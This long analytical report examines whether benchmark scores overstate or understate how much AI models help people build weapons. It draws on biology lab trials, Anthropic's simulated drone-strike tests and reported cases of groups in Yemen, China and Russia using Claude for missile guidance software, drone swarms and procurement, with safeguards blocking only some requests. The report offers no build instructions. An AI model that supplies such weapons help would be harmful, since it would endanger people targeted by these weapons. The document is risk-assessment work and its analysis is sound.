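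Wan and Zhu also checked whether their virtual laboratories were realistic. About 76 per cent of the results agents received came from the records or from programs the researchers had fitted to the same laboratory's data. When they hid some recorded measurements and had the programs predict them, the median error was 2.47 per cent. That error is small, but the programs are this accurate only close to what the laboratory had already measured, and no such records exist for a novel weapon.

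Both tests also leave out most of what goes wrong with equipment. The readings of real instruments slowly drift, but those of the virtual instruments in Q-DevBench don't yet, and Wan and Zhu exclude physical operation entirely. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that run physical experiments, distinguishes the conditions a system commands from those that occur and those the instruments record. Suppose an agent sets a furnace to 900 °C, but the sample reaches only 860 °C and the thermometer shows 890 °C. In a virtual laboratory, the sample reaches 900 °C unless the designers program it not to, so a high score there can't show that the agent would notice the 40-degree shortfall.

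### Why the computer and the bench disagree

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude from a review of the field that AI mainly improves performance on digital tasks. But they warn against directly comparing estimates from such different kinds of study, and the figures of 4.16 and 1.42 illustrate why.

Part of the difference between the two studies is arithmetic. If 55 per cent of novices can grow cells without a model, help can make success at most 1.8 times as likely, because the rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Hong and colleagues found that the success rate in this task rose by a factor of 1.25, but the odds of success, on which the 4.16 figure is based, rose by a factor of about 1.8. Comparing odds narrows the gap between the studies but doesn't close it. In the core sequence, by contrast, almost nobody finished. A larger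 trial would have given a more precise answer, though not necessarily one more favourable to AI.

Differences between the AI models can't explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the laboratory participants received newer ones before their study ended. The laboratory participants' models also ran without the filters that block dangerous biology, so refusals are unlikely to have limited them much.

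The tasks certainly differed, and even small steps towards realism lower scores. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to a well-known biology benchmark, requires models to answer in their own words and to find or open the relevant files. Accuracy fell by between 26 and 46 per cent, depending on the model, even though the tasks involved no laboratory work.

The bench trial doesn't fit very well with the idea that models supply the knowledge and novices lack the manual skill. Growing cells was the part of the core sequence that most novices managed, with or without AI, even though it was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Far more of them failed to assemble DNA, and part of the difficulty was computer work. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but their requests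 were correct about equally often.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that novices who could program scored 78 per cent with models and 17 per cent without on one computer exercise about DNA. The two results don't contradict each other, because the participants were different and this exercise was self-contained. But they suggest that success at an exercise may not carry over to a long project where nobody has laid out the problem.

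The exercise came from *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that also included a physical check. Chan and colleagues report that in three experiments a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by a model from 2025. Skill with code is more useful to an actor who has such a robot and can keep it supplied, because the robot does the handling.

Novices may also have used the models badly. In the computer study they often did worse than the models alone, and in the laboratory study 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Beginners may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found that the heaviest users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that people simply needed to use the models more. People who are struggling probably ask more questions, which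 would hide a benefit.

If the main explanation is that novices used the AI poorly, people with some training should gain more from it. Chan and colleagues mention junior researchers who successfully edited genes with the help of the AI system CRISPR-GPT. This gives the explanation some support, but it doesn't show what the researchers would have achieved without AI. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less in relative terms, although even a modest gain by a state could matter more.

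No trial so far distinguishes between these explanations. A trial that could do so would give bench work to both novices and trained people, and would measure planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately, as Chan and colleagues recommend. It would also give some groups a weaker model and others a stronger one. Hong and colleagues compared people who had models with people who had none, so even a clear benefit would not have shown that a model with a higher benchmark score helps more in the laboratory.

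## Weapon software in simulation and in the field

Researchers have published controlled trials of AI help with laboratory biology, but nobody seems to have published one for conventional weapons. The most direct public evidence comes from two documents that Anthropic released on 10 September 2026. One describes its simulated drone tests, and the other, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes people who used Claude to work on real weapons.

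Anthropic is reporting on its own models in both documents, and outsiders can't check most of the records. The company may gain from making its models look powerful and itself look vigilant, but it also has a reason to play down what its customers achieved. In the document on the drone tests, Anthropic argues for keeping advanced chips from authoritarian states, and the only rival model tested was Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of copying Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The figures could still be right, but it would help if someone else repeated the tests.

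### Twelve launches to hit a vehicle

In the main test, a model wrote software to fly a small simulated drone into a vehicle. Each trial consisted of twelve launches. After each launch, the model received the result, the flight path, the sensor records and pictures from the onboard camera, much as an engineer would after a real test flight, and it could revise its code before the next one. The starting positions varied from launch to launch, but the set was the same for every model. Anthropic ran five trials in each of nine settings, for a total of 540 launches per model.

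| | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits, parked and easily visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hits, same vehicle at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hits, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Median error in locating photographs | 181 km | 37 km | 47 km | 385 km | 384 km |

When the vehicle was a dull colour, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8 per cent of launches. No model consistently handled camouflage, decoys or a vehicle that tried to escape.

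The overall figures depend heavily on which settings Anthropic chose. The easiest setting accounted for about 48 of Opus 5's roughly 108 hits, and without it the model's overall hit rate would fall from 20 to about 12.5 per cent. Someone developing a weapon would care about the hit rate in the setting they expected to face, not the average.

The score also counts the launches a model used while it was still finding its mistakes. If a model missed with its first four launches and hit with the next eight, it would score 67 per cent, although its finished software had not missed once. Anthropic designed the score this way to reward models that reach a working solution early. The score therefore reflects both how quickly a model learns and how well its final program works.

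The 540 launches amount to fewer than 540 independent results. They come from 45 trials of twelve launches each, and within a trial each version of the code builds on the one before, so a bad early decision can spoil all twelve. Luck could easily explain the difference between 13 per cent for Mythos Preview and 10 per cent for Mythos 5, but not the difference between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

Anthropic attributes Opus 5's lead partly to how it worked. It changed about 9 per cent of its lines of code between launches, compared with 25 per cent for Mythos Preview, which was much more likely to rewrite its program from scratch. Opus 5 was also the only model that wrote its own small simulation of the drone to test its code before using up a launch. This is good engineering practice, and it's close to what a weapons team would want from an AI system when real tests are expensive. But simulating the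 drone was unusually easy here because the drone was itself a computer program, which a short set of equations could describe well. A real drone has physical flaws that are harder to model, such as a slightly bent frame or a motor that runs hot.

### The order changes with the task

Anthropic ran two other drone tests. In one, the software had to drop a weight within five metres of a target. Every model usually succeeded when the target stood still, including Sonnet 5, which did so on 92 per cent of flights. When the target moved slowly, Mythos Preview succeeded on 77 per cent of flights and Opus 5 on 76 per cent. When the target was a camouflaged car among obstacles, Mythos Preview led by 53 per cent to 44. In gusting wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28 per cent of flights, and no other model exceeded 7 per cent.

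The other test was to fly to a destination when satellite navigation might fail or give false positions. Kimi K3 flew competently when the signal was accurate, but typically finished more than a hundred metres from the destination when it was missing or false. Opus 5 got about a third of its flights within five metres when the signal simply dropped out, but no model succeeded in the hardest setting.

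The ranking changed more on a task unrelated to flying, in which the models estimated where 6,000 social media photographs had been taken, without searching the web. As the table's last row shows, Opus 5 came third, with a median error nearly five times that of Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks the Mythos models did better because they have more knowledge of the world and better vision. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 placed 16.7 per cent of the photographs within a kilometre and Sonnet 5 placed 9.9 per cent, so their order depends on which measure is used.

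This is evidence against relying on a single general score. Opus 5 ranked above the Mythos models on the strike test but below them on the photographs, and no single score could reproduce both rankings. The same three models beat the same two on both tasks, so a general score might still sort models into stronger and weaker groups while failing to identify the most dangerous one for a particular purpose. Assessors wouldn't know which skills mattered for a weapon that nobody has imagined, so they wouldn't know which ranking to use.

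### Whether the scores are a floor

Anthropic accepts that nothing can replace hardware tests, but says its results are "better interpreted as a floor rather than a ceiling". The models worked alone, without the internet, a library of finished solutions or a person studying the flight records. A motivated user would have all of these and could also fly real drones. Anthropic thinks such help would correct many of the mistakes that limited the weaker models.

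Both statements can be true if the floor applies to the quality of the software that a person could get from the model. It doesn't follow that a real drone would perform at least as well as the simulation. Suppose that a program hits with 80 per cent of its simulated launches. An engineer loads it onto a real drone, where vibration and a blurred camera cut the rate to 30 per cent. She makes twenty test flights, corrects the program and reaches 70 per cent. Her work raised the hit rate by 40 percentage points, but the drone still does worse than the simulation. With more flights she might have reached 90 per cent. These figures are invented, but Anthropic's results don't rule out either outcome.

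A real drone might do better than a simulated one in some conditions and worse in others. The simulation's graphics are much cruder than a real scene, which makes the vehicle easier to follow. But Anthropic notes that it's also easier to hide a vehicle in a simulation, and that real drones often carry better cameras. Some real drones also have a separate component for tracking the target, the task at which the models most often failed in the harder settings.

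Part of the argument for a floor also depends on hardware. Anthropic expects users to add real-world tests, among other things, but only some users can run them. An organisation with spare drones and somewhere to fly them could reasonably expect better results than the models got alone. Someone with only a laptop can add web searches and their own judgement, but even those may not help, since novices in the computer trial of biology tasks often scored lower than the models did without them.

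Anthropic gives two reasons for thinking the tests are still informative. One is that they separate strong models from weak ones, but any hard exam would do that, and it doesn't show that the same models would do better with real drones. The better reason is that people have already used Claude for this kind of work. Anthropic says it relies on those cases, not the simulations, to argue that the threat is real.

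### A rocket test in Yemen

The case that got furthest in the physical world involved a group in northern Yemen with three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, in place of human software engineers. It had one copy of Claude writing guidance software, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests.

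The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, the group returned to Claude to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. It banned the group's accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

The guided rocket reached "made" on the five levels of realization, but it is not known to have "worked once". No public evidence puts the ballistic missile or the glider above "designed". Trevor Ball, a weapons analyst at Armament Research Services, told the Associated Press that the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls northern Yemen, were nowhere near being able to produce hypersonic missiles, regardless of what they might be asking Claude.

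Anthropic did not say who the users were. A member of the Houthis' political bureau told AP it was "unreasonable and illogical" to think that the movement would depend on open sources for its weapons. He would probably have said this even if the users were Houthis. It seems unlikely that a group would be building guided rockets in Houthi territory without Houthi approval, but the users' link to the movement remains an inference.

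If the group did belong to the Houthis, it was part of a movement that already had some experience building weapons. Arab News' *How Iran and its proxies use Western technology to wage wars* reports that UN investigators examined the debris of a ballistic missile fired at Riyadh in 2020 and found welding marks suggesting that people in Yemen had assembled parts of its body. Hindustan Times' *How the Houthis built their war machine* reports that most seized shipments bound for the Houthis now contain parts, whereas they used to contain finished weapons, and that the movement can build some drones largely without Iranian components. Such an organisation is a capable actor in the sense used here, even though it isn't a recognised state.

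Some accounts give Claude a larger role than the evidence supports. RMF24's *Atakowali w sandałach, dziś używają AI. Sztuczna inteligencja pomogła im stworzyć rakiety*, a Polish report based on the Daily Mail, says that the Houthis learned from Claude how to build long-range missiles. It also says that nobody knows whether Claude played any part in the October 2026 strikes on Riyadh's airport, which killed 14 people. The Houthis could already reach Riyadh in 2020, before Claude existed, so the range of those strikes is not evidence that AI helped.

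*AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), Akash Shah's analysis for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, is more careful. Shah knows of no earlier public case in which a non-state group relied so heavily on a commercial coding tool, in place of engineers, to make ballistic missiles fly farther and more accurately. There is good evidence that the tool replaced engineers, at least for software, but not that it improved the missiles, because the only known flight was of a rocket, and it failed. Anthropic also says that the actors in its weapons-development cases already had hardware expertise and access to the hardware, so Claude made up only for a shortage of software expertise.

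It is also unclear how much the group would have achieved without Claude. Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, expects more such cases because AI spreads expertise. A reader, Clive Robinson, commented on the post that building a similar control system is a second-year undergraduate group project, that university rocket clubs do comparable work, and that plenty of free code exists. A blog comment is weak evidence, and student rockets usually don't have to hit a target. But the group built on freely available software, so Robinson may be partly right. In that case, Claude mainly saved the group time and the trouble of finding engineers. Ball thinks the Houthis, who already have Iranian-made missiles that can correct their course, probably want to depend less on Iranian shipments. Claude could help with that without giving them any weapon they lacked.

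### What one failed test can show

A rocket can fail because of its motor, its body, a loose connector or its software, and the public doesn't know which it was. Suppose that before the test an observer gave the guidance software an even chance of being sound. Suppose also that a rocket with sound software fails its first test half the time for other reasons, and one with faulty software 95 per cent of the time. After a failure, the probability that the software was sound is

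(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 34 per cent

So the failure lowers the observer's estimate from 50 to 34 per cent. A success would have raised it to about 91 per cent, because faulty software would rarely have produced one. These figures are invented, but first tests of rockets do often fail, and the more often they fail for ordinary reasons, the less an observer can learn about the AI from any one failure.

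The test shows that a group working with Claude got from the computer to a launch site, but the code and simulations weren't enough to make the whole rocket work on that attempt. The test can't serve as a check on the drone scores, because the group was building a different kind of vehicle, people were involved throughout, and no second group did the same work without AI.

Perhaps the most worrying detail is how soon the group went back to Claude. It was trying to use AI to make it more likely that it would learn the cause of each failure, which helps a team a lot if it can keep testing. It is unknown whether the advice was any good. In the tests built from laboratory records, one leading model's most common mistake was to accept an explanation without trying to rule it out, so the group may have tried to fix the wrong thing.

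Anthropic learned of the failure because the users came back to ask about it. They would have had less reason to mention a successful flight, so a company that monitors its own service will tend to hear about failures more than successes. Anthropic also could no longer observe the group after banning the accounts. The lack of any known working weapon is therefore only mildly reassuring about what the group has done since.

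Anthropic's five other conventional-weapons cases, three in China and two in Russia, provide little evidence about physical results. A small Russian team building software for a drone swarm got furthest, loading its code onto real circuit boards. The others produced documents, targeting software, intelligence briefings and purchasing work.

### The part that needs no workshop

Software features heavily in these cases because it doesn't have to be fabricated. A language model can design an airframe, a motor or a payload, but somebody then has to make it from metal, plastic or chemicals. When the model writes software, a computer translates the code into a form that the drone's processor can run, and somebody loads it. This takes a few minutes, whereas the makers of Fogbank needed years to get from the design to the finished material.

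Making software in quantity is just as easy. Each copy costs almost nothing and is identical to the original, so there are no manufacturing tolerances to hold and no bad batches. But every copy also has the same faults.

The later levels are still hard to reach, because software depends on the hardware it controls. A program adjusted for one drone may fly another badly if the second is heavier or has slower motor response. Anthropic lists hardware variation among the things that make it difficult to land a weapon where it was aimed. Guidance systems also have to be manufactured. Arab News' *How much firepower do Yemen's Houthis still possess?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Saudi-led coalition fighting the Houthis said it had destroyed three of their missile factories, including an electronics plant that built guidance systems. The coalition is a party to the war and may have exaggerated,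 but no coding tool could replace such a plant.

Software matters most when everything else is already available, as with cheap drones. An actor with working drones doesn't need to obtain parts or fabricate anything, so the probabilities for those two of the four steps become 1. Using the same invented figures as before, if AI raises the chance of sound software from 0.1 to 0.8, a small group that succeeds at testing one time in five sees its overall chance of success rise from 2 to 16 per cent. When the group also had to obtain parts and build the device, the same improvement raised its chance only from 0.12 to 0.96 per cent. A computer-only score should therefore predict success much better for new software on bought hardware than for a new machine.

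Some novel weapons could be of this kind. A swarm might consist of ordinary drones and be new only in how they act together, which is roughly what the Russian team was attempting. Once testers had the idea for such a weapon, they could learn a good deal about it from simulation. Flying many real drones together would still cause problems that a simulation might leave out, such as radio interference between them.

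Some weapon software doesn't have to be attached to a weapon. One of the Chinese actors used Claude to build a program for planning attacks on air defences, and produced 12 versions of it. The program was complete once it ran, although the quality of its advice was limited by its information about the other side's radars.

Software is also harder to take back than a machine, because closing an account stops further help but doesn't delete the code already written. The group in Yemen kept its simulation tools, though it had a limited supply of rockets to test. Anthropic expects shortages of materials to keep limiting such actors in many cases, and it considers studying whether AI can help overcome them a critical research task. One of its Russian cases suggests how AI might help. A procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers and prepare orders for goods with both civilian and military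 uses, so Claude helped with the supply of parts without designing any.

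## Whether computational scores overstate or understate real uplift

Claude gave weapon builders some kinds of help that no benchmark had measured. The group in Yemen asked it why a rocket test had failed, and a Russian procurement manager used it to find suppliers. This suggests that benchmark scores understate AI's usefulness to weapon builders. But the rocket failed after Claude had helped write its software, which suggests that scores overstate AI's usefulness.

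Whether a score overstates or understates uplift depends on what the reader concludes from it. Opus 5's 80 per cent strike rate describes simulated flights at an easy target. The score overstates uplift if an official takes it to mean that a small group could now build a strike drone when the group can't. If the official instead decides that the model is harmless because it failed against camouflage, and a skilled team could have fixed that problem in a week, the score understates uplift.

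### The argument that scores exaggerate

People who think that scores exaggerate usually argue roughly as follows:

1. Computer-only tests score tasks that testers can separate from the rest of a project.
2. Building a working weapon also takes practical skill, parts and physical tests.
3. AI does not make any of those easier to come by.
4. So a high score exaggerates how much AI helps people build weapons.

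In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give good reasons to accept the first premise. They observe that the easier a task is to score, the less it usually resembles professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards recall of the law, at which language models excel, while lawyers spend much of their time on work that has no single right answer.

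They also describe a tool that the software company Epic made to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so the test data contained a clue that the tool would not have when it was needed. Written troubleshooting questions can give away the answer in the same way, as the mention of gloves did in the centrifuge example. The sepsis tool was not a language model, and one case can't show how common the problem is, but it shows how a tool can score well in tests and work poorly in practice.

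The first premise is becoming less true as tests improve. The drone evaluations and TwinLab-Bench require a model to plan, test and revise, as an engineer would. A model's score of 45 out of 100 on TwinLab-Bench is less likely to mislead a reader than a score of 95 per cent on a multiple-choice exam.

The second premise has the most evidence behind it, from Los Alamos to A-Lab, though software that runs on hardware the actor already has is an exception. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why physical tests take so long by comparing AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have improved through a similar cycle of trying, recording and correcting, but it took more than two decades because mistakes on a road can kill people and developers could not just run the cycle faster.

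The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. In its view, self-driving cars took so long because AI learns inefficiently from data, and that could change. This is partly right, although teenagers also bring some sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. But even a very efficient learner needs some tests. For a weapons team, the dispute is about how many failures it would need to find the fault, which matters a great deal if it can tolerate only two.

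The third premise is false if taken literally. The procurement manager got help with parts, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that models help with laboratory troubleshooting. Models can also put much tacit knowledge into words, according to Brent and McKelvey.

The evidence better supports a weaker premise, that AI has so far improved design more than it has eased the rest of the work. The trials of novices suggest this, since models helped far more clearly with computer work than with lab work. The argument then shows only that a score overstates uplift if the reader assumes the whole project improves as much as the scored part. It also applies little to an actor who finds the later steps easy anyway, and it could stop being true if AI got better at those steps.

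### Physical limits and institutional limits

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument should not be applied in full to weapons. They expect slow change partly because experiments take time and partly because organisations are slow to adapt. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after the first power stations, until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers around it. The essay explicitly leaves out military AI, which they say has its own dynamics and involves classified capabilities.

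Kapoor and Narayanan addressed misuse more directly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had accepted that AI would change the economy slowly but thought its dangers might come quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who don't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. But they think causing a biological disaster still requires materials, equipment and tacit know-how, so they recommend defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

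So only the physical half of their argument applies to small groups. These defences also rely on something like the third premise, because they would lose some of their value if AI could help an attacker find a plan that needed nothing on a watched list.

State weapons laboratories are organisations, so both halves could apply to them. An industry team spent most of a year installing the AI model behind Aires Tide on a secure computer, and a weapons laboratory would also need to pass safety reviews and get its budget approved. The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI is adopted, and it counts the military among the users that matter most. As evidence that people don't wait for their institutions, it cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions while hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis. It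 also cites $800 million of Pentagon contracts with four AI companies.

But a doctor can adopt a chatbot by opening a web page, and a contract shows what a government has bought, which may differ from what it uses. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where adopting it requires building robots or refitting factories. It doesn't expect those barriers to last, partly because AI could help with the engineering and the paperwork. For now, though, they affect much of the work between designing a weapon and fielding it.

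### The argument that scores fall short

The opposite argument is mostly about capable actors:

1. Assessors test models alone, on small budgets and often without expert users.
2. Capable actors already have workshops and staff, and what they lack is ideas.
3. AI can search for designs that avoid the hard steps.
4. Where physical tests are cheap, an actor can make many attempts and needs only a few to succeed.
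5. So scores understate what AI adds for capable actors.

The first premise describes the drone evaluations exactly, which is why Anthropic called their results a floor. Other tests in the same document add two reasons to think that scores leave something out. In one test, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same fictional person. A typical case ran to about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes on average, but the score measured only accuracy, and an organisation short of analysts would care at least as much about speed.

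In the other, models estimated where people lived from their online posts, and Anthropic restricted the models' searches to prevent cheating and protect privacy. Anthropic suspects that a model without these restrictions would do better, but it is wary of testing this. Responsible testers will often limit weapons tests in the same way, but a hostile user won't work under those limits.

However, some assessments do include experts, such as Anthropic's crop exercise. Adding a human partner also does not guarantee a better result, since novices in the computer trial often did worse than the models alone. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems still struggle to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in long tasks. An experienced engineer could compensate for both weaknesses, but three amateurs might not notice them. There is thus good evidence that tests restrict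 models, but very little about how much more a capable actor would get out of the models.

The second premise is the least certain. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether weapons laboratories are short of ideas, so the case for the premise rests on arguments from other fields. The most developed is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on what very capable AI might do for the world.

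Amodei borrows the economic concept of marginal returns, meaning how much one more unit of something adds. If an air force has 100 planes and 80 pilots, 20 more pilots would let it fly 20 more planes, but another 20 would add nothing. He applies this to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and what limits progress when intelligence is plentiful. The possible limits he lists include the speed of the physical world, missing data, problems too complex to predict, human rules and the laws of physics.

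He thinks the returns are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually of a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress. He also thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also seem to have come later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR, now a standard gene-editing tool, but took another 25 years to realise what they could do with them.

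This is suggestive, but the delay may have had other causes. Biologists worked out the sequences' function by comparing them with viral genes, and they had few to compare in the 1980s. Amodei's essay is also about benefits, mainly in biology, and he presents its predictions as educated guesses. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei assumes AI will stay only slightly above the best humans for years. If AI became far more capable, the returns might be different, though it still couldn't shorten a two-year storage test.

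The record of weapons programmes gives the second premise limited support. Iraq had at least five bomb designs but no bomb, and China knew what it wanted from a jet engine long before it could build one. However, the makers of Fogbank had a new plant and still didn't realise that their material might be too pure. Capable actors have therefore sometimes lacked ideas, if "ideas" includes explanations of why something fails.

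### Physical experiments in a period of rapid progress

Amodei expects the other shortages to limit AI at first, but he thinks it will increasingly find ways around them, for instance by inventing a laboratory method that replaces slow animal experiments. If he is right, the scarcity of good physical tests could protect people from novel weapons only for a while.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) develop this possibility furthest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think it more likely than not that, after AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress will happen within a decade. They expect the new technologies to include weapons such as drone swarms and engineered pathogens, as well as some that nobody has thought of yet. They accept that the need for experiments and equipment would slow progress, but give three main reasons why it might not prevent such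 rapid advances.

The overall pace of technology is an average across fields, so it doesn't depend on the slowest one, but building a particular weapon still depends on its own slowest step. The point about averages is more worrying when applied to the choice of weapon, because an inventor can work in whichever field allows quick experiments.

They also argue that abundant AI labour would let researchers plan each experiment far more carefully, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulation. Work on the fusion laser at Livermore partly supports this, though its scientists had years of real failures to learn from. The third reason is that AI researchers could train for the equivalent of a million years on a single subject, or combine expertise from many fields. This may help more with generating ideas than with physical work such as operating furnaces.

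MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take roughly a 1,000-fold increase in research effort. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for physical limits, and their conservative projection of the actual increase is 10-million-fold. This leaves a large margin, but the tenfold allowance is an assumption, and it only works if enough thinking can make up for any physical delay. If part of the work takes a fixed time, as in Amdahl's law, no increase in research effort can make up for it.

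They answer that, in the longer run, robots would take over the physical work as well. In March 2025 they wrote that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person", but were improving rapidly. If robots did become as capable as skilled technicians, the third premise of the argument that scores overstate uplift would no longer hold. The forecast is coherent, but nobody has yet tested it by building a weapon or any other product this way.

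### Designs chosen because they are easy to make

The claim that AI can search for designs that avoid the hard steps deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it undermines the use of average success rates. Suppose that only one computed design in fifty can be built in a particular workshop. A design picked at random then has a 2 per cent chance of working out, but an inventor with a thousand designs probably has about twenty that can be built. She needs only one of them and, if the claim is right, can use AI to search for it instead of picking at random.

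Average success rates also tend to come from projects with fixed targets, such as A-Lab's list of compounds. They may be a poor guide to what inventors could do when free to choose what to make, as the Lancet's makers were.

One objection is that she has to know which twenty designs can be built, and she has no reliable way to predict that. A simple model helps show how the strength of this objection depends on how unreliable the predictions are. Assume that ease of building is normally distributed, with most designs near the average and few at the extremes, and that the workshop can manage only the easiest 2.3 per cent. A program predicts how easy each design will be to build, and the inventor tries to build the one it predicts will be easiest. The quality of the predictions is their correlation with the designs' actual ease of building, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect.

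| Designs to choose from | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 8% | 33% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 2.3% | 13% | 59% | over 99% |

The percentages are the chance that the workshop can build the chosen design. If the predictions are useless, choosing among even 100,000 designs doesn't raise that chance. But mediocre predictions help a lot. At a correlation of 0.5, choosing among a thousand designs raises the chance from 2.3 to 33 per cent. Better predictions help more than extra designs. With a thousand designs and a correlation of 0.2, the chance is 8 per cent. Increasing the number of designs to 100,000 raises it to only 13 per cent, while increasing the correlation to 0.5 raises it to 33 per cent.

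So the reply is right that the predictor matters most, but the predictor doesn't have to be very good. Engineers already have crude rules, such as using commercially available parts and avoiding fine tolerances. These rules probably work well for a new arrangement of ordinary components. They are much less useful for a new material, and in A-Lab's case the calculated stability of the targets did not clearly predict which ones the lab could make.

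Aires Tide is the best real example of such a search. Its designers could rely on simulations calibrated on earlier vehicles, so their predictions were presumably far better than mediocre. An inventor working on an unfamiliar principle would predict less accurately, which puts her further to the left in the table. She could improve her predictions by building cheap prototypes, but that again favours actors with workshops.

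Selection also makes the winning design look better than it is. If predicted and actual performance have a correlation of 0.5, the best prediction among a thousand designs is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the average, but the design itself is only about 1.6 above. The difference comes from luck or from an error in the program that happened to raise this design's score. Larger searches produce more extreme winning predictions and therefore a larger gap. An actor who searches can thus do much better than the average success rate suggests, but still worse than the simulation of the chosen design predicts.

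Good evidence from drones and centrifuges supports the fourth premise, about cheap tests, as long as the attempts don't share a fault that nobody can find. The premise doesn't apply to weapons whose tests are expensive, conspicuous or hard to interpret.

### The same model in three pairs of hands

Suppose that a state arms laboratory, an engineering firm and three amateurs all use the same model to develop the same new device. An assessor who knows the model's score but nothing about the users estimates that the model will raise any user's chance of producing a working device by 20 percentage points.

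| | State laboratory | Engineering firm | Three amateurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound design without AI | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Sound design with AI | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| All later steps succeed | 70% | 40% | 2% |
| Working device without AI | 21% | 4% | 0.04% |
| Working device with AI | 56% | 24% | 0.4% |
| Increase in percentage points | 35 | 20 | 0.36 |
| Increase as a multiple | 2.7 times | 6 times | 10 times |

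The figures are made up, but each difference has a reason. The laboratory's experts catch the model's mistakes, so they finish with better designs than the amateurs, and they also have machines, materials and a test site. For simplicity, the table assumes that AI doesn't help with the later steps.

The assessor is right about the firm. But reading the same score in the same way understates the laboratory's uplift by 15 points and overstates the amateurs' by nearly 20.

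The errors also change direction if the assessor measures uplift as a multiple. An estimate that the model makes anyone six times as likely to succeed would still be right for the firm, but it would be too high for the laboratory, which gains a factor of 2.7, and too low for the amateurs, who gain a factor of 10. Two people could therefore agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the score overstates uplift. For a single attempt, the increase in percentage points is usually more informative, because a very small chance of success is still small after a tenfold increase. The multiple becomes important when there are a great many amateurs.

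The laboratory's result depends on the claim that it lacks ideas. If it already had a 70 per cent chance of a sound design, AI would raise its overall chance by only 7 points, and the assessor's estimate of 20 points would be too high for the laboratory as well. For the amateurs, the type of device matters. If they could buy every part and test the device in a field, so that the later steps succeeded half the time, AI would raise their overall chance by 9 points instead of 0.36.

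### Today's level and the trend

A computational research score could overstate real uplift and still track changes in it. If a model's score rises from 20 to 40 while real uplift rises from 2 to 4 percentage points, anyone who takes the score for the uplift will greatly overestimate its size but correctly conclude that it has doubled.

Anthropic uses its drone evaluations this way, "to show the trajectory of model capabilities". For this purpose, the simulations don't have to match reality as long as simulated and real performance rise and fall together.

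There is little evidence on whether computational scores overstate or understate real uplift. The drone evaluations mostly compared models available at about the same time, so they show the difference between strong and weak models more than change over time. The later Mythos 5 did no better on the strike test than Mythos Preview. Project Fetch, which Anthropic repeated with a newer model, is more useful, but it involved one robot and mainly showed progress in writing code. For laboratory work, the large bench trial provides only one data point, so it can't show a trend.

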